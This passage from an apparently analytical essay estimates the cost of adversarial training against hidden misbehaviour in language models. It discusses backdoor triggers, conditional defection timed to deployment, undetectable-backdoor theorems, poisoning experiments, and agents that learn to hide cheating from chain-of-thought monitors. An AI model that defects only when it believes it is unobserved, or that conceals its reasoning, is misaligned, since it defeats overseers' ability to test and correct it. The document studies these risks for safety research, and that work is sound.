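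Developers may also want more than one example. Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked texts per round, and finding 200 examples independently at this rate would take 33 times as much compute as pretraining. But one example might be enough, because a developer with a single suspicious email could delete parts of it until the behaviour stopped, work out the trigger, and write as many new examples as the training required.

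The same arithmetic helps with the question of growth. Let *r* be the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour, *T* the number of tokens per prompt and *D* the number of tokens in pretraining. With *N* once more the number of parameters, the search takes this fraction of the pretraining compute:

$$\frac{2NT/r}{6ND}=\frac{T}{3rD}$$

*N* cancels out, so a larger model trained on the same amount of text needs the same fraction. One trained on more text needs a smaller fraction. A rare trigger therefore makes training against hidden misbehaviour take a lot of compute at any model size, but that compute doesn't grow faster than pretraining compute unless triggers also become rarer as models grow. They might, because a more capable model can recognise more specific conditions, but this is a guess.

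Random sampling is also the least efficient way to search, and Wu and Hilton tested how much better an adversary can do. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text of a given type, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. They compared methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token, using tokens whose true probability lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5. To learn the true values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, which is usually too few for the token to appear even once under random sampling.

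Methods that followed the gradient towards inputs producing the token, including an adaptation of GCG, did better than random sampling. So a failure can be very rare and still leave a gradient to follow. But one of these methods scores each position in the text separately, so it can miss a behaviour that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being identical. Wu and Hilton also point out that a method of this kind will probably fail whenever the adversary in adversarial training would, because both need an actual input that causes the behaviour.

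Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no triggering input and the estimate comes out as zero. Nobody had tried to hide anything in these models, so a concealed trigger would presumably be harder to find. Both studies also estimate probabilities from the model's internal activations. This can work when the search finds nothing, but it doesn't produce an input to train on.

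Developers can sometimes forecast rare failures from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to cause a bad behaviour and tracks how the highest of these probabilities rise as the sample grows. From 1,000 queries, it predicts the probability for the worst 0.001% of queries, which matter once users have sent 100,000. The forecast assumes that the worst queries continue a pattern already visible among less bad ones. A filter that reacts only to one company's name might not produce this pattern, because every email in the sample could have a probability near zero even if an email containing the name has a probability near one.

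### Triggers that are easy to recognise and hard to produce

In the cases so far, the model has not chosen its trigger, which has been rare by chance or by someone's design. A deceptively aligned model might choose its own by waiting for a sign that training is over. Evan Hubinger, lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, considered which signs it might wait for. He calls this strategy conditional defection, since the model behaves unacceptably only when a chosen condition holds. The best condition for the model is one it can check easily but nobody can bring about during training.

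Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. Suppose a model behaves badly only if its input contains these two primes. The model can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying the numbers, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the pair. As Christiano stressed, even a perfect understanding of how the model works wouldn't help the adversary, who could know the exact rule and still be unable to write an input that satisfies it. But if somebody eventually publishes the factors, a deployed model may well encounter them.

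This strengthens the argument about search. A company name is hard to find because the adversary doesn't know it, but looking inside the model might reveal it. With RSA-2048, the adversary can know exactly what triggers the misbehaviour and still be unable to produce an example to train on. Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe such an input instead of producing it.

An adversary that only has to describe an input may still be unable to show that such an input exists. It can show that the factors of RSA-2048 exist, because mathematicians know that the number isn't prime. But Hubinger also gives the example of a model that behaves badly when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and no one knows whether such a proof exists.

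Hubinger also gives a much simpler example, a model that checks whether the year is 2030. If the training data includes a lot of web text, the date is a good clue to whether training is still going on. Anyone can type "2030" into a prompt, so this trigger is hard to produce only if the model requires better evidence, such as several consistent news stories that it has never seen. The adversary would then have to forge future news well enough to pass the model's check.

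### How little a clean record proves

Hubinger worked out, for a simple case, how much evidence a long search provides when it finds no failures. The calculation assumes that the model has the same chance *p* of behaving acceptably on every step, in both testing and deployment, and that the steps are independent. It also assumes that, before testing, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

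After *n* acceptable steps, high values of *p* have become more likely, and the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)*p*^*n*. The chance that the next *m* steps are all acceptable is *p*^*m*, averaged over that density:

$$\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n}\,p^{m}\,dp=\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is therefore

$$1-\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

The risk comes to just under 1% with a million clean test steps and 10,000 deployed steps, and almost exactly 50% with a million of each. To keep it at 1%, developers need about 99 clean test steps for every deployed step. If the 7-billion-parameter model answered 10 million prompts a day for a year, this testing would take about 60 times as much compute as pretraining.

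Hubinger found nearly the same number for a model that fails on purpose. A model that cannot tell testing from deployment might misbehave at random, which succeeds only if the first misbehaviour comes after testing. If the model behaves well at each step with probability *p*, and testing would catch any misbehaviour, it succeeds over *n* testing steps and *m* deployment steps with probability *p*^*n*(1 − *p*^*m*). This is highest when *p*^*m* equals *n*/(*m* + *n*), so a model that gets through testing then misbehaves in deployment with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). Even with this choice of *p*, testing catches the model half the time when there are a million steps of each kind, and about 63% of the time when there are only 10,000 deployment steps.

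The formula depends heavily on its prior. Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, but it gives no weight to the possibility that the model never misbehaves. Suppose developers instead give this possibility a 50% chance and apply the uniform prior only to the other half. After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next million steps falls from 50% to about one in two million. So a clean record can greatly reassure someone who already had good reason to trust the model. The risk is also lower if one unacceptable action is survivable. Hubinger estimates that if it takes two to cause a disaster, the probability is roughly squared, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

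But all of these calculations assume that deployment looks just like testing, and conditional defection makes that assumption false. This seems to me the real strength of the argument from testing. When failures occur at random, the formula gives a large but finite amount of testing, which developers could reduce with a better prior. If the model can tell testing from deployment, however, more tests of the same kind hardly help, because a model that waits until 2030 to defect will pass every test that looks like 2026.

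### The claim that no budget is enough

RSA-2048 is a single example, and someone might factor the number at any time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm could keep a secret key and use it to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

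Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, the firm can plant such a backdoor whatever training procedure the bank asked for. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even if the searcher can read the backdoored classifier in full. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help an outsider make a new one either, so finding one by luck wouldn't help the adversary find another.

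This rules out the search that adversarial training depends on, but an inspector might still notice something strange in the classifier. The second theorem shows that inspection can also fail for certain simple classifiers with one hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. If some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in these classifiers just by tampering with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data.

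Language models are very different from these simple classifiers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden this well can survive further training. They prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent cannot change. Adversarial training could not then remove the behaviour with ordinary updates, even if its adversary found a triggering input. However, developers would soon notice that training had no effect on the network.

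They also offer a defence that can sometimes disable a backdoor nobody can find. The bank can add random noise to several copies of an application and average the classifier's answers, so that a small enough alteration no longer changes the result. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) contains ARC's theorems about recognising a trigger when it arrives. The theorems concern a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function that answers yes or no and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then produces a second, backdoored function that changes the answer on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives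 either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

Choosing the trigger at random favours the defender. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose it, defence could be impossible even for very simple functions. With a random trigger and unlimited compute, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, defined as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers.

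For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the guarantee would therefore apply only if the backdoor affected well under one input in several billion, so the one-in-10^9 trigger in the sampling example is too common. Rarity makes a trigger harder to find by sampling, but it helps the defender in this game.

With limited compute, whether a defender can succeed depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can protect it. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence takes only about as long as running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. But for Boolean circuits of moderate size, a very broad class that can express almost any practical computation, no efficient defender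 does noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

Although the game is about recognition, the negative result also applies to search. If an efficient adversary could reliably extract the trigger from a backdoored circuit, the defender could run the same search and compare the result with the input it received. Since no efficient defender can win the game, no efficient adversary can reliably extract the trigger. The theorem does not rule out removing a backdoor without finding its trigger, for instance by training a new model from scratch. It also does not give a number of operations for a model of any particular size.

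### Whether training would produce such triggers

All of these backdoors require an attacker who knows cryptography. Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce a loss, so it seems unlikely to assemble a scrambled program with a secret key. Christiano and colleagues also think this is unlikely, and they note that anyone with the original key from their construction could easily spot the trigger. A full record of training may similarly help developers detect a hidden goal.

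The theorems show that no general method is guaranteed to find every trigger with a practical amount of computation. This matters to anyone who wants a guarantee, but I don't think we can infer much from it about how often training produces a trigger that nobody can find.

The reply to the objection is that a trigger doesn't need cryptography to escape the adversary. A model trained on a lot of dated text already represents the date in some form, so training would only have to connect that representation to its behaviour. RSA-2048 might not require much more from training, either. In Hubinger's scenario, gradient descent produces a capable model with a hidden goal, and that model devises a suitable test itself, so gradient descent doesn't have to build the test into the weights. Multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with a published one would then be ordinary reasoning. The whole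 scenario depends on whether training produces models that reason this way, which is a separate question.

However, the date example has a weakness as an argument about compute. A developer who suspects a date trigger could add each year from 2027 to 2100 to a thousand ordinary prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter model could read all 74,000 resulting prompts with about one eighty-thousandth of its pretraining compute. If the model reacts to the year alone, the hard part is thinking to test dates. The search takes much more compute if the model responds only to evidence that the developers cannot easily fake, and how much more depends on how well the model detects fakes.

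## The case that it need cost no more

The case for a lower cost starts with how capable a model must be to check news stories for signs of forgery before it misbehaves. Training produced that capability, so the parts of the model that would carry out the misbehaviour should already be active on the training data. Developers can look for them there instead of guessing the trigger.

### Malign failures and the machinery behind them

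Christiano made this argument in 2018, alongside his example of a search that doubles in length with every failure. He distinguished benign failures, in which the model meets something unfamiliar and performs badly, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but works towards something its developers did not intend. In a benign failure, the model may behave erratically, or an outsider may exploit the weakness. Christiano doubted that developers could eliminate every benign failure, or that they needed to, but he was more hopeful about malign ones.

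An image classifier that mistakes a slightly altered horse for a truck fails benignly, because the error serves no goal. Perturbation robustness means eliminating the many errors like this. An adversary looking only for malign failures has a narrower target. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Christiano pointed out that a robot army would not kill everyone by accident. Killing everyone would take so many coordinated actions that something in the system must be steering them.

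The intelligence behind a malign failure has to come from training. Gradient descent improves a part of the network only if it affects results on the training data, so a part that does nothing there, or almost nothing, cannot become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use parts that also run during training but lead to a different result under other conditions. Christiano illustrated this with aliens who simulate human evolution to breed mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they get, and tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way out. This motive is present while the humans solve ordinary problems, so the aliens don't need to stage a chance to escape to discover it.

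If this is right, part of the search needs at most one run of the model over all its training data. That takes about a third as much compute as pretraining did, because it needs the forward passes but not the backward ones. In the earlier example, finding a one-in-10^12 trigger by random sampling took 170 times the pretraining compute. Here the trigger's rarity doesn't matter, and a small sample of the data might be enough, since a goal that guides ordinary behaviour should be active on much of it.

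The ceiling covers only the compute for running the model. Somebody still has to interpret what happens inside it, and nobody knows what that would take for a deceptively aligned model, whose planning would look helpful on every training example. Christiano thought it would probably require an overseer much smarter than the model. He hoped to build one by amplification, which combines many calls to a weaker model to answer harder questions.

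Shah at first took the argument to mean that models cannot act intelligently outside their training distribution, which he doubted. Christiano replied that a model may well use its abilities in situations it has never encountered, and that he was claiming only that each of those abilities must have been useful in training.

### What planted backdoors reveal about the premise

Researchers can test part of this on a planted backdoor, because they know which training examples produced it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included some documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 such documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.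 The attack failed with 100 documents.

So part of the network can learn its function from a tiny share of the training data. Producing gibberish takes no intelligence, and by Christiano's definition it is a benign failure that an attacker can exploit, so this result doesn't refute him. Two other backdoors in the study are closer to what he had in mind. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Both behaviours take some competence, but the models presumably had it already, and the poisoned examples only had to connect it to a trigger.

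This supports the premise but makes it less useful. The machinery that carries out the backdoor's behaviour runs all the time and looks normal, because the model also uses it for legitimate work. Only the switch that activates the backdoor reveals it, and that switch can be small and almost always off.

Finding the trigger might still take little compute. If the 250 documents are spread at random, a developer who runs the model over its training data will reach the first one after about one 250th of the text. That takes roughly one 750th of the pretraining compute, and anyone would notice the gibberish. But this works because the attacker had to put the trigger in the training data. A hidden goal that arose by itself may have a trigger that appears nowhere in the data, in which case the developer can only examine the model's internals, which look harmless.

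### What "easy" has to mean

Christiano answers Shah's guess about worst-case guarantees by comparing how hard it is to learn the task with how hard it is to learn acceptable behaviour. If the task uses almost all of the model's capacity and acceptable behaviour is easy to learn, most of the compute goes into learning the task, and ensuring acceptability may add little. This argument does not depend on looking inside the model.

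He suggested that a property could be "easy" in two senses. It might hold even for a model with random weights, or any given model might be close to one that has it. Not plotting against the developers seems easy in both senses. A model with random weights produces noise, which won't carry out a plan, and a small change might be enough to stop a capable model from acting on one.

Perturbation robustness is harder in that the classifier has to draw the line between horse and truck in exactly the right place, whereas a model that only has to avoid irreversible harm can refuse in uncertain cases. Christiano guessed elsewhere that a network has to be larger to classify every altered image correctly than to get most of them right.

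A wide margin also makes checking easier. Suppose developers score harm from 0 to 100 and accept nothing above 50, and their only practical method of checking gives an estimate of a model's worst score that can be up to five times the true value. A model whose true worst score is 8 will pass, because the estimate will be at most 40. A model whose true worst score is 30 is also acceptable, but it may fail because the estimate could exceed 50.

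Shah also worried about how much compute each check would take, since most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the standard of good behaviour. Christiano expected the standard to take only somewhat more compute than the model itself, so checking would remain feasible. In another discussion, he imagined that about half of the overseer's training tasks would be attempts to verify that the current model is benign. That would roughly double the overseer's workload, whereas adversarial training multiplied the compute for image classifiers by about nine. However, his figure comes from a rough plan for a system that nobody has built, and it assumes a capable overseer, without which he conceded the approach would fail however much compute was available.

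A property can be easy to satisfy and still hard to check. A model that misbehaves on seeing the factors of RSA-2048 is very close to an acceptable model, since deleting a single comparison would fix it. Yet no practical search will find an input on which the two behave differently. If a property is easy in Christiano's two senses, the update cost is probably low, but the search cost may or may not be. The total stays low only if violations are also easy to detect, either because the margin is wide enough for a crude check or because the model's computation on ordinary inputs reveals them.

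Acceptability also has to be separable from the task. A critic of Christiano's approach objected that the two aren't separable when an AI does something as large as helping to prevent a nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe is then part of all the AI's reasoning. A model that refuses whenever it is in doubt may then be useless.

Developers could skip the search and reward acceptable behaviour along with good performance on the ordinary training data, which would add very little compute. But *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this secures acceptable behaviour only on average, and not when the inputs change. This approach also gives no protection against a deceptively aligned model.

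### One defect or many

Hidden misbehaviour might also need fewer of the rounds counted in the cost formula. Perturbation attacks keep turning up new failures, so developers have to keep searching. But a hidden goal might be a single defect, in which case one successful search might be enough, and developers could use the savings to make that search a long one.

On the earlier figures, the 1,000 attacked examples that Howe and colleagues used on several tasks would take about 8.4 million forward passes, at 64 steps of GCG each. Random sampling needs the same number, on average, to find a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 8.4 million. If finding that trigger once were enough to remove the behaviour, the two searches would take the same compute, and the search for hidden misbehaviour would take less if the trigger were more common. Attacks on embeddings take only about 14 forward passes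 each, so the search for hidden misbehaviour would match 1,000 of those if the trigger occurred in one prompt in 14,000.

But one goal can have many triggers. The agent that seeks red things can go wrong in many mazes. If developers find that it walks to a red vase and train it not to, it may learn to look for doors, or it may learn to ignore vases and keep seeking everything else that is red. Either change removes the failure they found, and training on that one maze doesn't favour the better one. In the second case, the developers are back to finding failures one at a time.

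Developers could respond by training on many different mazes, so that the agent cannot succeed by memorising exceptions. This is easy once they know that the problem is the colour red. If they have only one maze in which the agent went wrong, they must first work out what goal it was pursuing, and a wrong guess could lead them to choose the wrong training data.

There may also be more than one goal to remove. Christiano told Filan that he expects a "very fragmented, crazy mind" rather than an AI with a coherent set of beliefs and desires, and that developers would have to stamp out every desire that doesn't serve people. If he is right, a single defect is unlikely, although a model might still have far fewer unwanted desires than triggers for them.

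### What a fix costs once developers know the failure

The evidence is better on update cost, which seems to be small. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with a backdoor that made them answer English questions in German when a three-word trigger appeared, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. Weakening the backdoor took about as many examples as planting one that worked more than 80% of the time, which had required 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

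They also trained a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 2,000 of these examples, and the success rate fell to almost zero. Even at 200 tokens each, 2,000 examples come to about a millionth of the text in Pythia's pretraining.

Souly and colleagues do not report putting the trigger in the corrective examples. They knew the bad behaviour was unwanted German and trained against it directly. This is encouraging, because developers may be able to guess a bad behaviour without knowing what triggers it. But the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to weaken. They suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small number of weights, which would have confined the backdoor to those weights.

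*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study, tested whether AI agents can work out the fix themselves. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models.

| Failure | What the model does | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
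| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
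| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real aim | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model and send it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results, but could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

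For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. According to Anthropic's own summary, its agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and luck somewhat inflates the agents' figure because it is the best of many attempts.

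Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a high-end AI chip. At the chip's top speed, that is about 2 × 10^18 operations, or 0.002% of the pretraining compute in the 7-billion-parameter example. The best result for a failure typically came from about 150 scored methods, or roughly 75 chip-hours in total, which is 0.3% of the pretraining compute. This excludes the compute for running the agents, which Chen and colleagues put at about $4 an hour each. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost a little under $1,000.

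The models did lose some ability. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The tests were too small to distinguish drops of this size from chance in any single case, so the scoring program accepted them, but a drop in all ten cases suggests a real loss.

In a further test, the agents, now run by the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, their best training set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

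### Failures nobody has found

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew what failure they were looking for. Souly and colleagues planted theirs, and Chen and colleagues took theirs from public benchmarks, whose creators had worked out what the bad behaviour looks like and how to provoke it. Chen and colleagues also chose only models that scored below 90% on every safety benchmark, so that there was room to improve. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 10^9 would almost certainly get a perfect score on a 200-question benchmark, so they would have excluded it.

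Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with unknown or rare failures, their agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". The agents' success also depended on variety, since improvements they made using a single benchmark did not carry over to the unseen one. A developer who has found one strange email is closer to that position than to having several benchmarks of a well-understood failure.

Automated researchers might eventually do the searching as well, but people would then find it harder to tell whether the search had worked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data may also miss the same trigger, so their agreement that there is none is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

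Christiano also warned that if developers keep training against whatever they find by looking inside the model, its only remaining failures may be ones they cannot understand. He thought that developers with any doubts about their methods should treat even one catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than just train the failure away.

His warning concerns one of the two questions that divide the cases: whether training on a failure removes the behaviour or teaches the model to hide it. A single search may be enough if training removes the behaviour, even if that search takes a lot of effort, but if the model learns to hide it, each round of training makes the next search harder. The other question is whether developers can reduce the effort of searching, either by letting the adversary describe a failure without producing an input that causes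 it, or by letting it alter the model's activations directly.

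## Does training on found failures remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it?

Training on real failures that an adversary finds can still leave the behaviour in place, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model misbehaves when it has strong enough evidence that its training is over, such as news stories it has never seen. This evidence is scored from 0 to 1, and the model misbehaves whenever the score exceeds 0.6. The adversary forges news stories, but its best forgeries score only 0.8, so it finds only the failures between 0.6 and 0.8. The developers train the model to behave well on those, but it can still misbehave when the score is above 0.8.

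Two models would now fit the training data perfectly. One never misbehaves, and the other misbehaves only when the evidence scores above 0.8. Both respond correctly to ordinary prompts and to every forgery, so they have the same training loss, and the adversary's success rate falls to zero against either. But real news might score 0.95 in deployment, and the model with the higher threshold would then misbehave just as the original would have.

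### What a moving threshold does to the cost

Suppose the developers keep improving the adversary to find the remaining failures, and each round of training moves the threshold enough to make triggering prompts ten times rarer. If the adversary samples prompts at random, each search takes ten times as much compute as the last.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 initially triggers the behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier sampling example. The first search takes less than a millionth of the pretraining compute. The seventh, for a trigger found in one prompt in 10^9, takes about a sixth. The eighth takes 1.7 times the pretraining compute, and the ninth takes 17 times. Each search takes about nine times as much compute as all the earlier ones combined, so ten times as much compute allows only one more round.

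Perturbation training also makes failures harder to find, but that is its aim. Someone who wants to get spam past a filter has to search for a suffix that works, so making the search harder protects the filter, even if the attacker's effort rises more slowly than the defender's. A harder search hinders only the developers when the misbehaviour is triggered by next year's news, which nobody has to search for, or by a backdoor trigger that the person who planted it already knows.

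How much this matters depends on how often training moves the threshold and how often it removes the behaviour. Let *q* be the chance that one round of training removes it, and *C* the cost of the first search. The adversary finds a failure in round *k* only if the previous *k* − 1 rounds all left the behaviour in place, so the expected cost of the successful searches is

$$C\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left[10(1-q)\right]^{k-1}.$$

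This sum is finite only if *q* is greater than 0.9. At *q* = 0.95 it is 2*C*, and at *q* = 0.5 it is infinite. But the average is infinite only because of rare cases in which the behaviour survives many rounds. With *q* = 0.5, the behaviour has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving seven rounds, and the expected compute for those seven searches is about 0.3% of the pretraining compute.

So even unreliable removal could be practical if each round has an independent chance of success. If the same cause makes training move the threshold every time, *q* is zero and the searches keep growing tenfold each round. The sum also leaves out the final search, which finds nothing. Developers can't tell from that result whether they have removed the behaviour or only moved it beyond the reach of the search.

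### Which outcome training favours

In the toy model, the outcome depends on which change is easier for the training algorithm to make. Raising a threshold may take a smaller adjustment to the weights, but "always behave well" may be a simpler rule to learn.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training can favour a model that hides misbehaviour over one that doesn't misbehave. In their example, an AI agent negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose private messages. One version of the agent never discloses them, while a second keeps them private only when someone would notice a disclosure. When a reviewer can spot a disclosure, the two versions behave identically and earn the same reward. But sometimes training scores the result of a negotiation and misses the disclosure that made it possible. The second version can then earn more by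 disclosing private messages to close a stalled deal, so training reinforces its behaviour. This advantage grows the more strongly training rewards finished tasks.

The argument applies only where an unnoticed violation helps the model earn a reward. Adversarial training that only teaches correct responses to the failures found offers no such reward, so it favours neither removing the behaviour nor hiding it. Baum and colleagues also limit their claim to what training favours, and don't predict which policy a particular run will produce. Their argument suggests rewarding an agent for honestly reporting that it can't finish a task, which is an easy precaution. They expect this to make violations rarer, but not impossible, by reducing the pressure to succeed by any means.

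They also recount a 2025 experiment by Baker and others that comes closer to the toy model. The researchers penalised an agent for cheating that a monitor detected by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The agent went on cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened the gap between a model's compliance with and without monitoring from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95 across three test environments. The reward did not favour such a gap, and a control model showed none in two of the three environments.

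### Trojans that became stronger

In 2024, Hubinger and others found that adversarial training can make a model better at recognising its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this result as a case of training strengthening a backdoor. Casper and colleagues saw something similar, also in 2024, when they tried to remove trojans from a text generator.

They ran the experiment twice on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using a different dataset each time. Anthropic-HH pairs answers that people preferred with answers they rejected, and BeaverTails labels answers as harmless or harmful. In each run, they first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They planted eight trojans in the desirable examples, each linking a keyword such as "alpha" or "bravo" to a nonsensical sentence and appearing in 25 examples.

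Then they tried to make the model forget both the trojans and the undesirable text by training it on 10,000 desirable examples without the keywords. They compared three versions of this training:

- An adversary altered the embeddings of the input, in place of a search for real text.
- An adversary altered the activations in the fourth of the model's 32 layers, which is latent adversarial training.
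- Random noise of the same size altered the activations in that layer, with no adversary involved.

In the first two versions, the adversary tried to make the desirable answer less likely and did not look for the keywords or the nonsensical sentences. Casper and colleagues then measured the model's loss on each trojan. A higher loss meant the keyword had become less likely to produce its sentence, and a lower loss meant the trojan had become stronger.

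Latent adversarial training removed trojans better on Anthropic-HH, while embedding attacks removed them better on BeaverTails, even though the trojans were the same. All three versions made a trojan stronger in some configurations and at some stopping points. Casper and colleagues plot these changes during training but do not quantify them, so the result shows that strengthening can happen, but not how large or how common it is.

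This result also doesn't fit the toy model very well. The adversary never found a keyword, so the training could not have taught the model to avoid failing on found keywords. Random noise had the same effect, which suggests that the adversary was not essential. One possible explanation is that the researchers had planted the trojans in desirable examples, and further training on desirable examples may have strengthened what the model had learned from them. Developers who don't know the trigger would not see the loss on the trojan falling, and could easily stop training when the trojan was stronger than at the start.

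Training against one kind of attack can also make a model weaker against others when no trojan is involved. Casper and colleagues adversarially trained an image classifier on small pixel changes and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. In most runs, the classifier was less robust to these attacks than before training at most of the points they checked. Some runs made it more robust, and earlier researchers had found that the same kind of training could help against this set of attacks.

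### Misbehaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove this misalignment or only confine it to certain prompts. The content of the bad examples can become a trigger for it, even though the researchers didn't set out to plant one.

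One remedy is to train the model further on good examples. Researchers took versions of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. This was about ten times the rate without the instruction, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

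The training mostly removed the behaviour, although the remaining difference is real. In an earlier study that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts suggested coding. At those rates, finding a misaligned answer would take about five attempts without a coding cue and one or two with it. After the 10,000 conversations, it would take roughly 2,400 attempts without the cue and 240 with it. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different cues, but finding a failure after the training would take at least a hundred times as many attempts, even with the cue.

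Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training had a more worrying result. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned with the coding instruction. In another experiment, one fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. In both experiments, the training data contained bad behaviour in one context and good behaviour in another, so the model's conditional behaviour is less surprising than it would be after training on only good examples.

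A remedy called inoculation prompting came closer to concealing a behaviour completely. Developers who suspect that their data will teach a bad habit add an instruction during training that makes the habit seem appropriate, hoping that the model won't show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used data that teaches GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler, and added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Models trained without the instruction gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. Of the ten models trained with it, seven did so in at most 1% of answers when they received no system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer). When the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

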